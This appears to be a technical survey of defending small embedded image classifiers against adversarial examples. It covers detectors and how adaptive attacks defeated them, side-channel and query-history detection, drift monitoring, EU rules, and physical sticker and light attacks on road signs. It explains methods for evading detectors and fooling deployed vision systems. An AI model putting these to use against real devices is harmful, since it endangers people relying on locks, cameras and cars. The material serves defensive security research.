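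Consecutive frames look similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and a device can merge each run into one alarm. The harm a false alarm does depends on how the device responds. Waiting for another frame delays a lock by a fraction of a second, but sounding a siren disturbs the neighbours.

### Confidence and repeated runs

The simplest detector flags an image when the model's highest class probability falls below a threshold, such as 90%. This should catch attacks like DeepFool, whose examples leave the top two classes almost tied. But an attacker can simply push further. The C&W attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

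max( highest other score − target score, −κ )

where κ is the lead that the attacker wants for the wrong class. At κ = 0, a bare win is enough. At κ = 5, the attack keeps going until the wrong class leads by 5, which makes it about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. Even plain FGSM, which does not aim for confidence, made Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network very sure of its wrong labels.

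Feinman and colleagues proposed measuring uncertainty in a way that is harder to control. Their detector runs the model several times with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units, and compares the answers:

U(x) = average of ‖p‖² − ‖average of p‖²

Here p is the list of class probabilities from one run, and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. If two runs give 90%/10% and 10%/90%, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If both give 90%/10%, U is zero. The detector flags images with a high U. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs per image, which would take about 9 seconds on the plain microcontroller in the earlier table. A developer who applies dropout only to the last layers can save most of that time by running the earlier layers once.

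### Activation statistics

A classifier computes its class scores from a list of activations, h(x), that summarises the image. In the MLPerf Tiny CIFAR-10 classifier, h(x) has 64 numbers. Images of the same class tend to produce similar lists, so a detector can check whether h(x) is typical of the predicted class.

Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector compares the list with those of the N training images s in that class:

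K(x) = (1/N) · sum over s of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

A training image with identical activations contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at distance 2σ contributes 0.02. The detector flags images with a low K. It has to store the activations of every training image, which for CIFAR-10 takes over 30 times as much memory as the classifier.

Lee and colleagues (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance instead. It replaces the stored images with one average list μ for each class and a covariance matrix C, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together:

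D(x) = √( (h(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) )

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ scales deviations relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that is 5 above average on only the first has a distance of 5, while an image that is 5 above average on only the second has a distance of 0.5. The detector flags images with large distances.

### A second classifier

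A developer can also train a network to tell adversarial examples from clean images. Grosse and colleagues add an "adversarial" class to the existing model. Gong and colleagues train a separate network that takes the image as input. Metzen and colleagues attach a detection network to the model's inner layers, so it reuses some of the model's computation. All three methods need adversarial examples for training, and the networks may learn to detect only the attacks that produced those examples.

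The table gives rough costs for the MLPerf Tiny CIFAR-10 classifier, storing activations as 8-bit numbers and the Mahalanobis statistics as 32-bit ones.

| Detector | Extra memory | Extra work per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | almost none | one comparison |
| Dropout, 30 runs | almost none | up to 29 more inferences |
| Kernel density, all training images | 3.2 MB | 320,000 multiply-adds, 5,000 exponentials |
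| Mahalanobis distance | 11 KB | about 4,200 multiply-adds |
| Extra class in the same model | under 1 KB | 64 multiply-adds |
| Separate network of the same size | 96 KB | one more inference |

The Mahalanobis detector needs little enough computation to run on almost any microcontroller, but it requires the output of an inner layer, which the supplier of a purchased model may not expose.

### How Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors

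Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including all of the above except the confidence threshold and the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed a year later. They first ran the C&W attack on the model alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They then redesigned the attack for each detector that the first attack had not defeated. The table shows how much larger the average L2 change had to be to get past six of the detectors.

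| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | L2 change needed, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network, MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false positives | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| Kernel density, MNIST | caught, rate not given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
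| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | about 0.2 → 1.1 |
| 3 × 3 blur, MNIST | 80% no longer fooled the model | no increase |

The second classifiers did worst. Metzen and colleagues' network caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack, but far fewer from C&W. On CIFAR-10, the two simpler designs had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks. To beat a separate detection network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one larger network with an extra "alarm" class, whose score is

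(detector output + 1) × highest class score

The detector's output is positive when it classifies an input as adversarial. The merged network treats the alarm as an extra class, whose score is the highest real class score multiplied by one plus the detector's output. If the highest real class score is 8, a detector output of 0.5 gives the alarm a score of 12, so the network flags the input. An output of −0.5 gives it a score of 4, and the network returns the real class instead. An ordinary C&W attack on the merged network, aimed at one of the real classes, fooled the classifier and the detector together every time.

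To evade kernel density detection on MNIST, the attack included a penalty whenever the density estimate K fell below the median for training images. The penalty was unnecessary on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial example already looked more typical of its wrong class than the original image did of its correct one.

The first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then fixed several random settings of the dropout and searched for a perturbation that fooled all the resulting networks at once, much like expectation over transformation, and this succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluation that ended after the first attack would have reported a working defence. Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break, because it forced the attacker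 to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10. Even so, a change of 1.1 spread evenly over the image is about 5/255 per value, which remains invisible.

Another detector worked only because of a quirk in MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of the image, so border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tend to make them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images there.

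Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and trained the defended model on the other half. Examples computed on the attacker's own copy of the extra-class defence fooled the defended model 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended model.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

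Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a strong detector could build a strong classifier from it. Suppose that a detector labels a clean image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The following classifier then resists every attack on that image up to ε/2:

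1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the incoming image for something the detector accepts, and use that label.

If ε = 8/255 and a pixel has a clean value of 100, an attacker with half the budget can raise it to 104, and the search then covers values from 100 to 108. The search must find an image the detector accepts, because the clean image is within range. The image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the clean one, and every image the detector accepts within that distance is labelled correctly. The argument works for all 3,072 values at once and for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

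Nobody knows an efficient way to do the search when the detector is a neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector with no equally fast classifier. Tramèr argues, separately from the proof, that a shortage of data rather than computing time seems to limit current robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but it does much worse on new ones.

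The theorem can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them, including feature squeezing, implied classifiers more robust than any known at the time. Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

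Certified defences closely match the factor of two. The best certified detector in Tramèr's comparison reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. A detector may therefore roughly double the perturbation size that a device can withstand, but claims of a much larger gain warrant the same doubt as claims of a record-breaking classifier.

### How AdvScan reads the power supply

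A vendor may hide a model's scores and inner layers from the company that builds the model into a product. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) instead measures the chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the numbers the processor handles. If an adversarial example that the model labels "deer" produces different activations from an image of a real deer, its power trace should differ too.

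They put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and measure the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current. To keep the recordings short, they measure only the model's final layer. Before deployment, they record traces for about 100 benign inputs in each class, filter them, choose one at random as the template and correlate the rest with it. This gives a set of normal similarity values for each class. For every new input, the system then works as follows:

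1. It records 5,000 voltage samples during the final layer and notes the predicted class.
2. It applies a band-pass filter that keeps only frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, where benign traces have a consistent peak.
3. It calculates the Pearson correlation between the filtered trace and the template for the predicted class. A value of 1 means that the two have the same shape, and 0 means no linear relationship.
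4. It compares the correlation with the benign values in a one-sample t-test, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.00001.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC with a Cortex-M4 core and an STM32L562RE with a Cortex-M33. The models classified CIFAR-10 images, handwritten digits and spoken commands. The attacks were FGSM and PGD with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1 (about 25/255), and three versions of C&W. In 318,400 tests, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples, 26 on the Cortex-M4 and 14 on the Cortex-M33, and raised no false alarms.

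The templates take up considerable memory for a microcontroller. At 16 bits per sample, each trace takes 10 KB, so templates for ten classes take 100 KB, slightly more than the MLPerf Tiny classifier itself. Power traces also depend on the individual chip, so the manufacturer has to calibrate every unit with about 1,000 inferences, and again after any change to the model.

The whole process takes about 2.6 milliseconds with the chip's own analogue-to-digital converter, compared with 0.96 milliseconds for inference alone. Sending the trace to a second chip raises the total to about 13 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 milliseconds over a slow one. The device can hold back the model's answer until the check finishes, or act on it at once, in which case an alarm may come too late.

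### Doubts about AdvScan's figures

The statistical test, as printed, should raise false alarms almost constantly. Its formula is

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

With the 100 benign values as the sample, x̄ is their mean, s is their standard deviation, and μ₀ is the similarity value of the new input. This tests whether the new value could be the true average of the benign values, not whether it could be one of them. A benign input one standard deviation from the mean gives |t| = 10, which is above the detection threshold of about 4.7. The detector would flag any input more than 0.47 standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, that includes nearly two-thirds of benign inputs.

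Paul and Zuzak do not say what value of n they used, but it may have been 1, since they describe the method as needing a single measurement. The alarm would then sound at 4.7 standard deviations, with a theoretical false-positive rate of 0.001%, which fits their results much better. Even this lower rate means 26 false alarms a day at 30 frames a second, and it is correct only if the normal distribution holds far out in the tail. They checked this with 100 values per class, too few to show what happens once in 100,000 inputs.

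It is also unclear how the on-chip version can work. To record a 26.25 MHz signal directly, a converter must take more than 52.5 million samples a second. The external converter takes 105 million, but the ones on the two chips take only 5.14 and 5.33 million. At those rates, a 26.25 MHz signal would appear, if at all, as a false signal at about 0.55 or 0.40 MHz, mixed with noise from other frequencies. A detector might still find something useful there, but it would need a different filter from the only one Paul and Zuzak describe. They do not say which converter produced the detection results. If it was the external one, the accuracy and the 2.6 milliseconds come from different systems.

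The chosen frequency, 26.25 MHz, is exactly a quarter of the external converter's sampling rate. The peak there could be the chip's clock, if the equipment took four samples per clock cycle, or an artefact of the converter. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) had used the same STM32F303RC to detect tampering with a model's weights, and its peak was at 225 kHz. Michscan needed at least five traces of one fixed input, whereas AdvScan needs one trace of an input that changes every time.

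The filter is also very narrow for such a short recording. At 105 million samples a second, 5,000 samples last 48 microseconds, and a filter 20 kHz wide takes about that long to respond to a change. Its output can therefore be little more than a steady wave. Because correlation doesn't depend on the wave's amplitude, the comparison may mostly measure whether the trace and the template line up in time.

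The reported inference time of 0.96 milliseconds is too short for a whole CIFAR-10 classification. Paul and Zuzak give it as the time for "the user model" without saying which of the three models they mean. At its top speed of 72 MHz, the STM32F303RC completes about 69,000 clock cycles in that time. Its core can do at most two multiply-adds per cycle, or about 138,000 in total, while even the small MLPerf Tiny ResNet needs more than 12 million. The figure might refer to the final layer or to a very small digit model. If a full inference takes hundreds of milliseconds, the 1.65 milliseconds AdvScan spends on processing would add little to the total.

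The absence of false alarms is also puzzling because a CIFAR-10 model that just meets MLPerf Tiny's 85% accuracy target mislabels about one clean image in seven. If the model calls a cat a dog, AdvScan compares the cat's power trace with the dog template, and the two should match poorly. Paul and Zuzak do not say how many of the 318,400 tests were benign, or whether these included images the model got wrong.

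### AdvScan's adaptive attacker

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows AdvScan's method and alarm threshold. This attacker starts with a large perturbation, shrinks it until the alarm stops, and then checks whether it still fools the model. In 500 runs of each attack, it never did. But the attacker doesn't optimise the perturbation against the detector, which is how Carlini and Wagner evaded detection. Shrinking a perturbation makes it less likely to trigger the alarm but also less likely to fool the model, so an attacker who can only shrink it has little chance of success.

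A better attack would not need to predict the power trace, because the final layer's trace depends on the numbers that enter it. An attacker with a copy of the model could choose a photograph of a real deer and optimise the perturbation until the activations entering the final layer match the deer's. The chip would then do almost the same arithmetic on almost the same numbers, so the power trace should look normal. Carlini and Wagner's kernel density result concerns the same activations, and it suggests that those of many adversarial CIFAR-10 examples already partly match those of real images.

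Tramèr's theorem gives another reason to expect such an attack to work. If the CIFAR-10 model is 85% accurate on clean images and AdvScan stops nearly every attack up to 0.1, the theorem implies that a classifier could reach about 85% robust accuracy at 0.05, or nearly 13/255. That is far above the best RobustBench score listed earlier, 71.1% at 8/255. AdvScan may well be good at catching standard attacks, but its results are weak evidence of how it would perform in the worst case.

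### Electromagnetic signals and event counters

*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the radio-frequency signals a chip emits. The researchers held a probe near a Xilinx accelerator running at 150 MHz and recorded each inference with an oscilloscope. Their system splits the recording into segments, turns each into a spectrogram, and uses a small neural network to predict the input's class from it. On pictures of clothing, predictions from the useful segments were correct 23% to 70% of the time. An autoencoder for each class, trained only on benign recordings, then checks whether the combined predictions fit the label the vision model assigned.

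With a false-positive rate of 10%, the system caught on average 91% of PGD examples and 94% of C&W examples. It caught only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the examples from most attacks aimed at the "T-shirt" and "shirt" classes, which the model often confuses with similar clothes. At 30 frames a second, a 10% rate means three false alarms every second. The check takes 169 milliseconds, and good results on the clothing images required an oscilloscope taking at least 2 billion samples a second, so the method suits an inspection station better than a doorbell. Ding and colleagues call an adaptive attack "extremely hard" because electromagnetic signals depend on the computation in a complicated way, but they did not try one.

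*AdvHunter* (2024) uses hardware performance counters, which many processors already contain, to count events such as cache misses and wrongly predicted branches while a program runs. The detector therefore needs no probe or resistor, and it can work with a model that outputs only its final label. Paul and Zuzak list its accuracy as 98.74%, which does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. If its false-positive rate were the remaining 1.26%, a camera at 30 frames a second would raise more than 32,000 false alarms a day.

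*Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* recommends similar counters for AI chips in edge devices, as a low-overhead way to detect abnormal behaviour during hardware attacks. Adversarial images are harder to detect this way on a small microcontroller. An int8 network usually runs nearly the same instructions for every image, and a Cortex-M4 core has no built-in cache and only a few basic counters, so the counts may barely differ between a clean image and an adversarial one.

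## Monitoring performance over a device's lifetime

Detectors that judge one frame at a time cannot show that a camera's accuracy has been falling for months. Accuracy falls without any attacker as dust collects on the lens, the sensor ages or a tree grows into view. Measuring the fall requires correct labels, which people supplied for the laboratory test images but nobody supplies for the frames a doorbell camera records in use. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on very small devices, lists scarce labels and the lack of on-device validation among the constraints that hardware designers should plan for. Developers therefore track other quantities that tend to change when accuracy does.

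### Substitutes for accuracy

The simplest substitute for measuring accuracy is average confidence, the mean of the model's highest class probability over many frames. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy. A model that meets this condition on clear images may not meet it in fog, so a fall in confidence suggests that accuracy has dropped but doesn't show by how much. A model can also be confident when it is wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues' network was under FGSM.

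Class frequencies measure how often the model predicts each class. If a doorbell's "person" rate rises from 5% to 15% of frames, the street may be busier or a spider may have built a web across the lens. Input statistics, such as a brightness histogram, help distinguish these causes because they do not depend on the model. They can reveal a dirty lens or a failed night light, but they hardly change under a perturbation of 8/255 that raises some pixels and lowers others.

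Comparing consecutive frames catches labels that flicker, but misses a mistake the model makes in every frame. Comparing the model's output with a second sensor, such as a motion detector that responds to body heat, is more informative. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of frames, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one has an error rate of 6% or more, though the comparison doesn't show which.

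Measuring accuracy itself requires many human-labelled images. For a model that is 86% accurate, 100 random frames give an estimate with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 4,600 frames, or 128 MB of uncompressed 96 × 96 colour images. The device must choose the frames at random, because sampling only those the model is uncertain about would underestimate its accuracy.

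The table gives rough costs for a person detector with 96 × 96 colour images.

| Signal | Memory | Data sent | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8 bytes | a few bytes per report | very low |
| Class frequencies | 4 bytes per class | a few bytes per report | shows when people come and go |
| Brightness histogram | 1 KB | up to 1 KB per report | may show when lights are on |
| Agreement between frames | about 5 bytes | a few bytes per report | very low |
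| Agreement with a second sensor | a few bytes, plus the sensor | a few bytes per report | depends on the sensor |
| Human-labelled samples | 27 KB per stored image | 27 KB per image | other people see the images |

*TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy and lower radio traffic among the main benefits of running a model on the device. Sending images off the device for labelling reduces privacy and adds radio traffic. A manufacturer could instead label images from a few test units whose owners have agreed, but those units may not age like the rest.

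### The CUSUM change detector

A fixed threshold on average confidence either misses small falls or reacts to every bad hour. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector adds up small shortfalls until they amount to something:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ) − k )

Here xₜ is the average confidence of batch t, μ is its normal value, and the slack k is the shortfall below μ that the detector ignores. S starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold h.

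Suppose that normal confidence μ is 0.90, the slack k is 0.01 and the alarm threshold h is 0.10, and that confidence falls to 0.87 and stays there. Each batch is 0.03 below normal, or 0.02 after subtracting the slack, so each adds 0.02 to S. The fifth batch brings S to 0.10 and triggers the alarm. A fall to 0.80 would trigger it after two batches. One bad batch at 0.85 raises S from zero to 0.04, and four normal batches bring it back to zero. A lasting fall to 0.89 never triggers the alarm, because the shortfall equals the slack.

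The detector stores one number between batches and needs a few additions per batch, so any microcontroller can run it. Choosing the settings is harder. If confidence varies between frames with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 1,000 independent frames varies by only about 0.005. But if the scene changes only once every 50 frames, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20 independent views, and its average varies by about 0.034. That is more than the fall the detector is supposed to find, so false alarms would be common. A developer can reduce this variation by spreading each batch over a whole day, which also evens out the difference between day and night. In the example, the alarm would then come on the fifth day.

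### Drift and targeted attacks

CUSUM can detect drift because drift affects many frames and lasts, but a targeted attack may need only one frame, when someone wants the lock to open. In a batch of 1,000 frames with an average confidence of 0.90, one attacked frame can lower the average by at most 0.90/1,000, or 0.0009, even if its confidence drops to zero. CUSUM's slack is more than ten times that. An attacker whose frames have a confidence of 0.50 could insert 25 into every batch without raising the CUSUM statistic S. An attacker who aims for high confidence, which the C&W attack allows, would raise the average.

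Smaller batches don't solve this, because at a batch size of one, CUSUM becomes little more than a confidence threshold, which attackers can evade. Unlike drift, attacks can also use frames chosen to keep the monitored value normal. A year without alarms from a drift monitor is therefore decent evidence that the lens is clean, but almost no evidence that the device hasn't been attacked.

### Detecting an attacker's queries

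An attacker who sees only the model's outputs usually has to submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of inputs and searching it for such sequences with a neural network trained to recognise similar images.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced the network with fingerprints. For a 32 × 32 colour image, their system works as follows:

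1. It rounds the 3,072 pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 out of 255, so that most small changes disappear.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the image and computes a cryptographic hash of each position, mixed with a secret random number. This gives 3,053 hashes.
3. It keeps the 50 hashes with the highest values as the image's fingerprint.
4. It flags the image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

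If every value differs by 1/255 between two queries, about 2% of the values cross a rounding threshold and roughly two-thirds of the windows stay the same, which is enough for a match. If the difference is 8/255, only about 3% of the windows stay the same, so the method relies on attackers taking small steps.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although it needed 19 to 48 to detect the Boundary Attack. When it rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker could wait for the system to clear its query history, but with one reset a day the fastest attack needed 1,092 days.

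Later attacks removed most of this protection. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used a defence's rejections to learn how different successive queries had to be to avoid detection. This raised attack success against four such defences, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a randomised attack that also evades Blacklight, whereas Blacklight detected at least 95% of runs of the competing attacks. A defender can respond by flagging images that are less similar to earlier queries, but this also flags more harmless ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper bounds on detection rates from this trade-off.

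The trade-off is especially bad for a fixed camera because its ordinary frames look alike. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on a mixture of 5,000 unrelated images, 2,000 stills from camera feeds and attack queries. At default settings, its false-positive rate averaged 31% in the CIFAR-10 tests and 42% in the ImageNet tests, mostly because of the stills. The stills made up 29% of the harmless images, so the CIFAR-10 figure is consistent with Blacklight flagging nearly all of them. Tuning removed the false positives but cut the share of attack queries caught to 67% and 54%, respectively.

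Lee and colleagues add a second check, which tests whether the model's probability for the first image's class follows a pattern across a run of at least 15 similar images. An attacker chooses each query using the previous answer, so the probability tends to shift steadily, while on harmless stills it should fluctuate at random. This caught at least 98% of the queries from every attack, with average false-positive rates of 0% and 6%.

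This method may raise more false alarms on real video. Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills in their main test, which removes any pattern over time. They also tested 100 sequences of successive stills and had no false alarms, but that only shows that the rate is probably below 3%. At 30 frames a second, a visitor walking towards a doorbell would produce a smoothly rising probability for "person", which is the kind of pattern the check is designed to detect.

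### Storing the history on a device

A Blacklight fingerprint contains 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1.6 KB. Li and colleagues call 2 GB for a million queries negligible on a server. A camera would produce about 4.1 GB of fingerprints a day at 30 frames a second, or about 138 MB at one frame a second. The largest flash memory on any chip in the earlier table is 16 MB. Shortening each hash to 4 bytes would cut the daily total at one frame a second to 17 MB, which is still slightly too much.

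Hashing also takes time. A 96 × 96 colour image has about 27,600 window positions. If one hash takes 10,000 clock cycles, a 100 MHz processor needs almost three seconds per frame. Moving the window ten values at a time instead of one cuts this to about 0.3 seconds, and Li and colleagues found that larger steps had little effect on detection.

A microcontroller could keep the last 1,000 short fingerprints in 200 KB of RAM, but cutting the power would erase them. An attacker would need three years to get the 1,092 resets on Li and colleagues' server, but about 36 minutes on a device that restarts in two seconds. An attacker who has bought the device can also ignore its alarms. Huckelberry and colleagues' surrogate attack would probably not trigger any alarms, because its 50,000 queries were different photographs. Li and colleagues leave surrogate attacks to other defences, such as adversarial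 training. Stateful detection therefore suits an online service, or a gateway that collects frames from many cameras, much better than a single cheap device.

### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to repeat the measurement, which requires another frame and one more inference. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1% of frames, only one pair of frames in 10,000 would produce two. Consecutive frames are correlated, so the real improvement is smaller, and a printed pattern that stays in view may cause the same error again. Checking with a different kind of sensor helps more, because the attacker then has to fool both.

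If the doubt remains, the device can enter a safe state, which the designer must choose in advance. A cutting machine can stop, and a front door can stay locked from the outside as long as people inside can still get out. A drone has no equally simple option. The device can also call a person, but this works only if someone is available and alarms are rare enough for that person to take them seriously.

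Each response also gives an attacker something to exploit. An attacker who cannot open a lock may be able to make it refuse everyone, or trigger so many alarms that the owner turns the monitor off. If the device falls back on a weaker sensor, an attacker can force the switch and then fool that sensor. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker could flood a similarity detector with harmless but similar images. Each alarm sent by radio also drains the battery. Designers can limit how often the device sends alerts while still counting every alarm, and should check that the fallback is no easier to attack than the model.

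### Why updating the model is difficult

Lasting drift calls for a new model, but many embedded products cannot easily receive one. Some have no radio. Over a slow link of 5 kilobits a second, the 325 KB MLPerf Tiny person detector would take almost nine minutes to arrive. To recover from a failed update, the device should keep the old model until the new one works, but two models of that size take 650 KB, more than the MAX78000's entire flash. Devices without batteries can also lose power during an update. For these, Raghuwanshi and colleagues discuss saving progress at checkpoints and using a fault-tolerant bootloader (the program that starts the device).

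The device must also reject an attacker's fake update. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found TLS, the standard protocol for securing internet connections, too demanding for microcontrollers that run machine-learning models. The same survey considers it feasible to use secure boot, which lets a chip refuse software without a valid signature. A signature protects the update from tampering even over an insecure connection, but it does not stop an eavesdropper from reading the model.

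The manufacturer then has to find training data that reflects the new conditions. Raghuwanshi and colleagues propose federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send model updates instead of images. Training still needs some kind of label, and an attacker who controls what a camera sees could influence the result. According to *What changes after deployment?*, almost no application studies cover devices that adapt to continuing change. An update can also remove protection, as ordinary fine-tuning did in Thorsteinsson and colleagues' experiments, so the manufacturer has to repeat the adversarial tests after each update.

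### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes monitoring duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. The main technical rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or minimum score.

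Providers also need a plan for monitoring the system after sale, as part of its technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027. It also postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain biometric systems
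- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a safety component that needs third-party assessment

Machinery will have its own rules, due to apply by the second date. Many embedded cameras will fall outside all these rules because the amended definition of a safety component excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. For example, a camera that counts free parking spaces is probably not high-risk.

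Providers have little official guidance on how much robustness is enough. Only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in Article 15.

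The transitional rules may discourage updates. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old model in place if they fear that retraining it would count as such a change.

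## Physical perturbations in front of the camera

Most of the attacks described so far set pixel values directly, but an attacker in front of the camera can only change the scene. They can stick a printed patch on an object, cover its whole surface with a pattern or shine a light on it. The change has to work from several distances and angles, but no perturbation budget limits how much it can alter each pixel value.

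### Why 8/255 gives no assurance

On a 96 × 96 colour image, a 14 × 14 patch covers about 2% of the pixels, or 588 of the 27,648 values. It can change each of these values by up to 255 steps, compared with 8 steps for a perturbation of 8/255 across the whole image. In a linear model with inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and weights of equal magnitude, the whole-image perturbation can shift the score by up to 867 times that magnitude, and the patch by up to 588 times, about two-thirds as much. If the weights differ, the attacker can increase the patch's effect by placing it where they are largest.

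Adversarial training at 8/255 varies a pixel of 100 only between 92 and 108, while a patch can set it to 0 or 255. Patches can also be too large for certificates to cover. A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 8.7, about 60 times the distance of 0.14 covered by the certified network described earlier.

An attacker's patch must still work after printing and image capture, and under changes in viewpoint, distance and light (*AdvScene*, 2026). Attackers usually optimise the patch over random rotations, scalings and brightness levels, a method called expectation over transformation, and add penalties that keep it smooth and printable. Distance also changes the patch's size in the image, so a sticker that covers 2% of the frame at four metres covers 8% at two metres and 32% at one.

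Some attacks use only light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected off a round mirror made a model read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Another attack flickers LEDs too fast for people to notice. Because many cameras read an image row by row, the flicker appears as stripes across the sign. Retroreflective patches look harmless by day and take effect only when headlights shine on them.

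### Stop signs and commercial cars

Stop signs became the standard target early. RP2, a 2018 attack, puts stickers on the sign and had a reported success rate of 63.5% against a research model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. For years, most other evidence came from research models.

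Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 or 2024 cars from best-selling US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign (RP2, SIB and FTE), computed each on two public models, and drove the cars past the printed results.

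The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign, with three runs of each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The overall rate hides a serious failure in one product, since RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its own paper.

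Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what they call spatial memorisation. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second was still in memory a minute later, and the car cleared it only after driving past the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car see a fake sign, one moment is enough. If fⱼ is the chance that the attack works in segment j of the approach, and the segments are independent, then

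hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five segments and a 50% chance of success in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. The table applies the first formula to Wang and colleagues' outdoor measurements on research models, of which the attacker had complete knowledge.

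| Attack | Sign hidden, average over frames (%) | Sign hidden, with memory (%) | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 0 of 10 |

Memory cannot explain all of the cars' resistance, because the one car without it also withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that failed had memory. Much of the rest is probably because the attacks transferred poorly to an unknown model.

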